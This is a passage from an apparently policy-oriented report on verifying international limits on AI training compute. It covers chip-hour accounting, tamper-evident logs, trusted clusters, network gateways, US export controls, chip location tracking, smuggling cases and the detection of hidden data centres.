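| 100,000 | 876 million | 8% | more than 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.76 billion | 0.8% | more than 99.2% |

Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Inspectors would count the hours when the chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers. They would then calculate how many operations the declared jobs needed and convert these into hours:

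chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on a job. It ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, and about 50 per cent is common for training. Inspectors have to assume a high figure, because if they assumed a low one, the operator could run its declared jobs more efficiently than they expected and use the time saved for undeclared ones.

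Assuming too high a utilisation is unfair to honest operators. Suppose the chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and an honest operator trains permitted models all year at 40 per cent utilisation, but the inspectors assume 50 per cent. They would credit only four-fifths of the hours the operator used. That leaves 175 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for more than two forbidden runs, even though none took place. The unexplained hours would be too few for a forbidden run only if the inspectors assumed no more than about 43 per cent, three percentage points above the true figure. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, but they still expect wide margins of error. They think accounting based on outside sensors suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing.

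Cloud providers could keep a rougher account with data they already have. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes multiplying peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips for each customer, then checking the total against the hours the provider billed. This would show how much computing a customer bought but nothing about the customer's model. A customer could split a large job among several providers, so the providers would have to share their figures. The method also relies on the provider's own logs. The provider's government may accept these, but a rival state would worry that the same government had ordered the provider to falsify them.

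### Records that are hard to falsify

Many later proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In this design, software built into each chip pauses the job at random moments and copies the part of the AI model in the chip's memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The chip keeps the hash where the operator cannot change it. When inspectors later ask for the copy, the operator has to hand over the unaltered copy, because nothing else matches the hash. The timing is random because an operator who knew it could load a harmless model just before each copy is made.

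Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumed that each chip would save one snapshot every ten days on average. He calculated that examining sixty chips a year from a cluster of 100,000 would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that continued for 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations beyond the legal threshold. Snapshots from before the threshold would not prove a violation, because the operator could still have stopped in time. Spread over a year, that much training would occupy about 4,000 Nvidia H100s at full speed, or 4 per cent of the cluster, and inspectors would need to include only one of these chips in their sample. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they would have to examine about 24,300 chips.

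Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to watch for runs of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, it would take about 232, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

Baker and colleagues propose that chips use a secret key to sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model or answer. Developers have already released a limited open-source version. The signature shows that a certificate is authentic, but the operator might delete one it wanted to hide. The chip could also keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so that inspectors would notice if one was missing.

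Non-AI jobs are a problem for both schemes. Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network or modelling the climate, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from logging for now. Even if only 8,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example were exempt, they could complete the forbidden run in a year.

### Repeating part of the work

A chip's log contains only fragments of a model. To show where the fragments came from, the operator would hand over a transcript of the training run containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (complete copies of the model saved at intervals). Inspectors would pick a checkpoint at random, repeat the training from there to the next one, and compare their result with the operator's. They would allow for small differences, because these chips can give slightly different results for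 the same calculation. To check inference, they would rerun a sample of the prompts.

Repeating only some segments of a run takes much less computation than repeating all of it. Suppose the operator saved 1,000 checkpoints during a permitted run of 10²⁶ operations. Using 1,000 chips, inspectors could repeat one segment in about 69 hours and 36 segments in about 104 days. With 10,000 checkpoints, 36 segments would take the same chips only about ten days, but each checkpoint may take up terabytes, so the operator could have to store tens of thousands of terabytes.

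The number 36 comes from the sampling formula used earlier for missile canisters. If 8 per cent of a cluster's records are falsified to hide the forbidden run, and every false record fails its check, then checking 36 random records will expose at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.92³⁶, or 95 per cent. For a large set of records, this probability hardly depends on the total number.

A careful cheater would try to violate both assumptions. If records cover jobs of different sizes, far fewer than 8 per cent of them could be false. If a single record out of 10,000 hid the whole run, 36 picks would find it only 0.36 per cent of the time. Inspectors could prevent this by picking chip-hours at random and checking the job that used each one. A government could also divide the run among ten clusters of the same size, so that only 0.8 per cent of the records at each were false. Thirty-six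 checks shared among all ten would then have about a 25 per cent chance of finding a false record.

Some false records may also pass the check. If half do, the chance of catching the cheater with 36 samples falls to 77 per cent, and inspectors need 74 samples to raise it back to 95 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to produce records that pass. An operator could join parts of two different runs and present them as one, so that only the segment containing the join is false. If the run has 1,000 segments, 36 random checks would have a 3.6 per cent chance of including the false one. Inspectors would need a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters. An operator could also submit "training" code that just reads a finished model hidden in the data. Repeating that job would reproduce the declared result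 exactly, so inspectors would have to examine the code as well.

Overstating how long real jobs took might be the simplest way to cheat. If every declared job ran but took 8 per cent less time than recorded, all 36 samples would pass, and the forbidden run would fit into the time saved. Re-running sampled jobs therefore cannot replace the chip-hour account, which has its own problem with utilisation.

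Kimpson and colleagues combined re-running with power measurements, but even under the strictest conditions they could not rule out hidden work of up to 5.9 per cent of a machine's capacity at peak speed. The example cluster's capacity at peak speed is about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If the same percentage applied there, up to 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations could go unnoticed in a year, nearly twice the size of the forbidden run. The percentage is a cautious upper limit from an older chip, so a real cheater might manage much less. Still, nobody has yet shown that the two methods together could enforce this threshold on a cluster this large.

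Inspectors have some defences against false transcripts. Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters generated by a known procedure, which would stop an operator from presenting one long run as several short ones. The operator would also log a hash of the settings and training data before starting, when it could not yet know what the snapshots would contain. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

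In reinforcement learning, it is hard for an operator to commit to the data in advance, because the model produces much of it during training. Shavit saw no obvious solution. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data, but they report that experiments on such defences have been limited and do not rule out new attacks. Other researchers had fooled the original re-running method by 2023.

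Accurate records would sometimes fail the check too. If 1 per cent of them did, a sample of 36 would contain at least one failure about 30 per cent of the time. As with an odd neutron reading from an SS-25, inspectors should investigate a failed check before anyone alleges a violation.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running a job requires the model, the code and the data, which are the operator's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposed doing it in a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator would first give the inspectors only hashes of its transcript. Later, it would bring the real files into the cluster, where a program would confirm that they matched the hashes, repeat the chosen segments and report whether the check succeeded. The same cluster could test whether the finished model complied with other rules, for example by measuring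 its performance on an agreed exam.

Baker and colleagues explain how each side could protect itself. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers so that the operator could not rig the result. The operator would control the space around them, search people as they left, block radio signals and limit how much data came out. A single pass or fail result reveals very little, but an inspector following up a suspicion would need to see more. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how much intermediate information could leave. AI systems might eventually do this follow-up, since the operator could have the systems' memory wiped afterwards.

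Customers' prompts also need protection. Nobody can reproduce an AI system's answer without the prompt, so the operator would have to keep conversations it might otherwise delete. It could store them itself, give inspectors only hashes, and open the conversations selected for checking inside the trusted cluster. Inspectors would then never read the conversations, but anyone who broke into the operator's storage would find more of them.

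The trusted cluster could reproduce results most easily with the same type of chip as the declared cluster, but inspectors may suspect that a rival country's chipmaker has hidden a back door in it. They could instead convert the job to run on chips they trust and check that the results approximately match. They could also imitate the original chip in software, but according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed, this would multiply the cost by about 10,000, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

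Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They think a government might come to consider its AI models' code as sensitive as the locations of its nuclear weapons. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building a mutually trusted cluster among the unfinished tasks.

### Watching the cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps inside a cluster could show inspectors what the chips exchange during a job, but the traffic is far too heavy to store in full. A connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps would have to record random samples. Links between chips in the same server are even faster, and tapping them would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or supply the keys.

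Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put the taps at the data centre's outer boundary, where there is much less traffic. Everything entering or leaving would pass through a gateway that works as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where the operator could hide a message. Some of the replacement values have to be random, and both sides generate those together so that neither can choose them.
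2. It holds the packets briefly and sends them out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message either.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy, so it can confirm that nothing else is being sent.

Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes and ask the operator to produce the original data in a trusted facility and repeat the work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting false records even if only one record in 1,000 were false. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, because each can observe the other's devices through the splitters.

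The gateway would show only what crossed the boundary, so an operator could still train a forbidden model and keep it inside. The gateway is meant to stop the results from getting out, which helps less against a government that is willing to use the model within the building and needs only short answers from it.

An operator could also hide small amounts of data in a chatbot's ordinary answers. Honest reruns of a job differ slightly, so inspectors have to tolerate some variation in the wording, and the operator could use that variation as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token (a word or part of a word) could carry about a tenth of a bit this way. If 200,000 chips each wrote 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could send out about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The remedy is to make AI output exactly repeatable. Cankaya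 and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026 as evidence that this is possible at scale.

So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues think that existing hardware can handle such speeds and that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

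### Slow links between groups of chips

Inspectors could avoid looking at jobs if the cluster were physically unable to do a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing it into pods of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a pod would have fast links to each other, but their connection to everything else would be fast enough for text and too slow for the corrections that chips share during training. At the speed assumed earlier, one pod would need about 62 years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so a forbidden run would need many pods working together.

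A rough calculation shows how slow the connection could be. If we again assume that each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second, a pod writes 256,000 tokens a second and, at about 17 bits each, needs a connection of roughly 4.4 megabits a second. If the pods tried to train a model with a trillion parameters and sent a two-byte correction for each one, the corrections for a single training step would amount to two terabytes and take about six weeks to send at that speed.

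The margin is smaller in practice. Streaming services wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, and a connection fast enough to carry that formatting could send the same corrections in about 11 hours. If the operator also compressed the corrections a hundredfold, sending them would take about six and a half minutes. Inspectors would therefore want the formatting added outside the pod, and they would have to lower the limit as methods for training over slow links improved.

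The scheme is attractive mainly because the operator reveals almost nothing. Inspectors would check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think the scheme needs only minor changes to existing technology and consider it one of the most promising options if governments need verification soon. They acknowledge that it could block permitted uses, such as producing video, and might stop working if companies change how they develop AI.

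Reinforcement learning is one such change, because pods allowed to send out text can also generate training data for a model elsewhere. Limiting incoming data would help, since the pods would need regular copies of the updated model to keep contributing. But it would also make an ordinary software update take weeks, so the operator would need a supervised way to load new models.

### Chips that report on themselves

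If a chip had the right security features, inspectors could confirm what it has run without adding sensors or taps. Nvidia's H100 already has some of these features. It supports confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data secret even from the computer's owner and can produce a signed statement of which program ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used similar technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit. In that pilot, partners cooperated to test a model, which is much easier than proving to a rival government that a whole cluster ran only what was declared.

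Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a government that owns them. They note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated the use of confidential computing to verify AI workloads as needing research and development. That autumn, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring this approach depends on does not yet exist.

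Adding a separate processor may be easier. In one design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a simple security processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in. The processor could save samples of the AI chip's memory, count its operations or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, while building the same protection into the chips themselves might take three to five years. According to Baker and colleagues, funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024.

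The same processor could stop the chip from working unless it regularly received a new licence. Whoever issued the licences could then switch off a rival's data centres, which few governments would accept. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also offer the option of letting the operator's own chips issue the licences while inspectors monitor all communication with those chips. Inspectors would then know about every licence but could not refuse one.

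### Cameras, visits and staff

Almost all of these methods depend on the equipment staying as the inspectors left it. An operator who could run an extra cable past the gateway or reconnect two pods would defeat either scheme. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips, check their identifiers and point cameras at them to show whether anyone removed, added or altered any. Both sides would also monitor what passed through the building's doors. The report cites START's continuous monitoring as a precedent for this. It rates chip-counting inspections as highly feasible within a year and joint perimeter monitoring within two. *Summary*, a March 2026 restatement by their institute, MIRI, says inspectors could use such methods almost immediately if they had access to the data centres.

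Inspectors can use cameras and visits to establish which chips are present and how they are connected, but not what the chips have computed. Cameras and visits also reveal the data centre's layout and size. Baker and colleagues would reduce the risk of spying by having inspectors review the recordings on site, with the operator's staff present. The operator could take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices to check that they had no other function. Inspectors could also examine the building's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to rule out a hidden room full of chips.

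A cluster's staff are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, where they could compare the operator's declarations with what they know. An engineer who had spent a month on a large training run would notice if the declaration for that month listed only weather forecasts. If everyone had to go, and every visit lasted equally long, the employer could not tell who had reported something.

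These programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that involved only a few loyal, closely watched people in a violation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, but as AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

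## Can controls on chips replace checks on their use?

Inspectors need access to a cluster's building, records or staff to check what it has run. They would need much less access to enforce a rule about the chips themselves, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed and an inspector can count chips without learning what they compute. A ban on the chips would correspond to the INF Treaty's ban on a whole class of missiles, whatever warheads they carried. The main chip rules in force in December 2026, American export controls, are far less strict. They restrict what China can buy, but China and the United States both still have enough chips for many frontier training runs. A hardware limit strict enough to make checks on use unnecessary would shut down almost all AI computing.

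### One country's controls and a shared limit

The INF Treaty bound both governments, and each admitted the other's inspectors. An export control is one government's rule about what its companies may sell abroad. The United States limits the chips China can buy but does not limit its own chips. China has not agreed to this limit, so it has good reason to evade it and little reason to help anyone check it. Beijing objected in July 2026 when three more chip measures moved into the annual US defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

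China also restricts the trade. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reports that Beijing has put up barriers to chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker, to promote domestic suppliers. Those suppliers are still well behind Nvidia, but if they catch up, China will have a supply of fast chips that doesn't appear in American sales records.

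Export controls could still make a later agreement easier. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI computing in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that would have to cooperate. They also suggest that if strong export controls and good security preserved the United States' lead, it might not need an agreement for a while, because it could control frontier AI through domestic law. Both arguments carry much less weight once two rivals each have large clusters.

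### How the rules define a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, classifies chips by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. An Nvidia H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800 either way.

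The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to export chips to China if they scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800, a version of its A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. A year after the first rule, the Bureau dropped the link-speed condition and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, which made it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones.

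The 2023 rules also applied beyond China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade law firm's summary, lists both licence requirements for all 22 countries under a US arms embargo and a duty to notify the government about some high-end gaming chips. A later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an accelerator, to the controls.

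| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB a second | Licence needed for China |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area | Licence needed for more countries, and for companies based in them |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB a second | Case-by-case review for sales to China, instead of likely refusal |
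| November 2026 | Combined TPP of 12 million in one data centre or several linked ones | Licence needed to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed the policy. Exporters still need a licence to send H200s to China, but officials no longer presume that they should refuse it. An independent American laboratory must choose and test a sample of chips from every shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory can check this easily because it does not need to know who will use the chips or why.

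The same rule caps a product's shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could have sent China up to 500,000. At the chip speed assumed earlier, these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The Bureau's stated aim was to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, which is different from preventing frontier training.

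### Bringing purpose back in

A chip's score does not show what it will be used for, so the United States adds rules about customers and uses. An exporter applying to send H200s to China has to certify that the sale does not break the rules on military users and uses. The buyer has to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

These rules depend on paperwork and on what companies know. The legal duty often applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The government can remove doubt by formally telling a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. When Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 about chips reaching China, his prepared statement relied on this standard. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports his statement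 that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

The rules also depend on where a company is based. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a company based in China needs a licence for its foreign offices too. Combined with the January rule, this means officials will consider a Chinese company's application for H200s case by case if the chips are going to China, but will presume refusal if they are going to the same company's data centre in Malaysia.

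A company can train a model on chips it does not own. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will sell Chinese companies a significant amount of computing. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to a law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s have that combined TPP, and they would need over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

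A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres. Eleven contracts would provide enough chips to finish the run in a year if slow links between the sites caused no delay. The rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", so a regulator would have to decide whether a customer running one job in eleven places has linked them. Data centres also need a licence if they start serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive.

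The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that online shops and social media show their users. The exemption spares a large business that the Bureau considers harmless, but it brings back the problem of telling workloads apart. Recommender systems can run on the same accelerators as language models, so somebody has to check that an exempted cluster is not training a language model.

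The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule was the only American export rule that had used a training threshold. It would have controlled the export of model weights, starting with models trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

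Few of the best permitted chips now reach China legally. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there, though it earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures now in the defence bill, would ban sales of chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

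### Keeping track of every chip

A shared limit would need a registry, a list of every chip with its owner and location. Each chip would have a unique identifier, serving the same purpose as the tags proposed for missiles. In a 2026 comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven included a location registry.

New chips would be easier to track than those already in use. Inspectors could register new chips at the factory and follow them through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Owners would have to declare the chips already in use, and inspectors would have to count them.

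A chip could also report its own location, which would save many visits. The check works like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

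distance ≤ signal speed × delay ÷ 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay puts the chip at most 100 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, or within 1,500 even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could not fake the reply by placing a relay in Singapore, because the relay would have to forward the random number to the chip and wait for the signature.

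The check is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so the server would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China. Cables take detours and computers need time to respond, so an honest chip may look farther away than it is. Inspectors can improve the estimate by using several servers.

Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore and answer location checks from there while the real chip worked in China. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on them to report their location.

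It is also hard to tell why a chip has stopped replying. It may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or switched off. If 3 per cent of a million registered chips (an invented figure) stopped replying in a year, 30,000 would need an explanation. If they still worked, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 14 weeks, so inspectors would want to examine any that were reported broken.

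Even a perfect location check would show only where the chip is, not what it is computing or whether a customer in another country is using it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act, another measure in the defence bill, would require American officials to make exported chips traceable. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose location signals or settle for audits at the buyer's site.

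Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because someone with a few stolen servers who knew the audit date could take them away in a van. INF inspectors, by contrast, named the site they would inspect only after landing.

The industry's public and private accounts of whether location checks are practical conflict. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but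 on 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the Chip Security Act to the defence package, which removed the last obstacle to its inclusion. Faisal expected Congress to release the package within days, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December the Act was not yet law.

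If the bill passes, American auditors may get regular access to data centres in many countries, which would be useful practice for inspecting clusters. But the law would cover only chips that leave the United States, so it would give Chinese inspectors no right to count chips in Texas. Beijing would also have little reason to trust a registry based on an American company's software.

### What smuggling has revealed

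The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It reportedly bought $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg report that Blackwell chips turned up in a Chinese data centre with ties to the company.

American investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed the next month. The government did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026. No charges were public by 1 December, and Huang has said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed did not divert chips. But Gioino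 quotes a senior congressman as saying that Huang admitted under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in a smuggling investigation.

The sales records in this case led investigators to a buyer, but a record of a sale in Singapore does not show where the chips are two years later. According to the Republican summary of the interview, Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold Megaspeed.

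Another case suggests how large the trade may be. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying American reports. At $30,000 a chip, that sum would buy at most 83,000 chips, and fewer after paying for the rest of the servers. Half that number could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, so adding them up would give only a minimum for the total.

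### Finding a hidden cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, sort the possible violations into three kinds and ask which measures would deal with each.

| Violation | Main measures | Last resort | When the measures start to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitored cluster runs a forbidden job | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeated jobs | Shut the cluster down | Harder and costlier with more sites, but no clear limit |
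| New chips go to an unmonitored site | Tracking from the factory, export controls, factory inspections | Halt chip production | When a small secret factory can make good enough chips |
| Existing chips work in a hidden cluster | Satellites, electricity records, sales records, informants | None | Below about 10,000 H100s |

They expect the first two problems to be solvable with today's technology, because governments could switch off a cluster or stop production if monitoring failed. This standard is generous, since both remedies would also stop all lawful work. Their analysis also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The third problem has no such remedy, because governments can't switch off a cluster they haven't found.

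Supply records give a rough idea of how many chips could be hidden. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, and it has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips could finish the 10²⁶ run in about three days, though hiding even 100,000 in one place would be difficult.

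Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI used public documents to find likely sites, then confirmed them from permits, company papers and satellite images. The data centres it identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

Large data centres can be recognised in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100s, needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it may have a row of cooling towers, and only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have any. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. An automatic classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all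 four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish at what size detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier.

Electricity records are also more useful for finding large clusters than small ones. Most buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. An investigator looking for a hidden 10-megawatt cluster would have to distinguish it from other steady users such as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. One estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide are above that size, so checking them all is realistic. A site with 100 chips draws about as much power as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions.

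All these figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners actively conceal their chips, nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, any of which could complete 10²⁶ operations within a year. Better training methods could greatly reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, and one of the proposals they compare would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and the container with 100 chips could do so in nine and a half months.

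For this reason, and because an operator can split one run among many small sites, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. But a registry must be extremely accurate to rule out a hidden run. If it missed 1 per cent of the world's chips, those 202,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in two weeks.

### What a strict limit would stop

A hardware rule could replace checks on use only if an owner's permitted chips, all combined, were too few for a forbidden run. The chip speed assumed earlier determines the smallest number of chips that could complete such a run in a year.

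| Size of the run | Chips needed to finish in a year | Share of the world's 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79,000 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁸ operations | 790,000 | 4% |

A country allowed slightly fewer chips than this could not finish the run within a year, whatever it told inspectors. If the United States and China each accepted the limit for 10²⁶ operations, together they would have fewer than 16,000 chips. Even at 10²⁸ operations, they would have fewer than 1.6 million, about 8 per cent of the world's present stock. A government could spread the run over two years, so the actual limits would have to be lower.

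The chips they gave up would include those that analyse medical scans, simulate proteins, forecast the weather and answer customers' questions. These uses already exist, whereas the conventional ground-launched missiles NATO gave up in 1987 were mostly plans. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess the commercial cost of the measures they compare. Current controls affect suppliers' sales. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, and the MATCH Act, the third measure in the defence bill, would restrict its sales and servicing there. A shared limit at any of these levels would cost far more because it would also apply to customers in the United States.

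Negotiators could make the controls less burdensome by exempting hospitals, universities or particular products, as the November rule does for recommender systems. But if an exemption depended on use, inspectors would have to check use again. Exempting small sites would avoid this. A hospital with 100 chips would need about 79 years to complete 10²⁶ operations by itself, so inspectors could leave it alone. But 79 such hospitals working on one job could finish in about a year if the slow links between them did not delay the work, so inspectors would still need to know who owned the small clusters and what connected them.

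## Which lessons carry over from missiles to chips?

Inspectors could count, tag and track chips much as they did missiles. They would have more trouble checking what the chips are doing, because an operator can change that with a command and because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of capability. Some researchers think early preparation could make these problems manageable. Others think verification was never the main obstacle, and that governments accept inspections only once they want an agreement.

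### Two scales for dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states have agreed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They place each technology on two scales. The first is distinguishability, or how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones. They judge this by the technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian development overlap, how its owners deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a military one. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration depends partly on cost, since cheaper technology spreads further.

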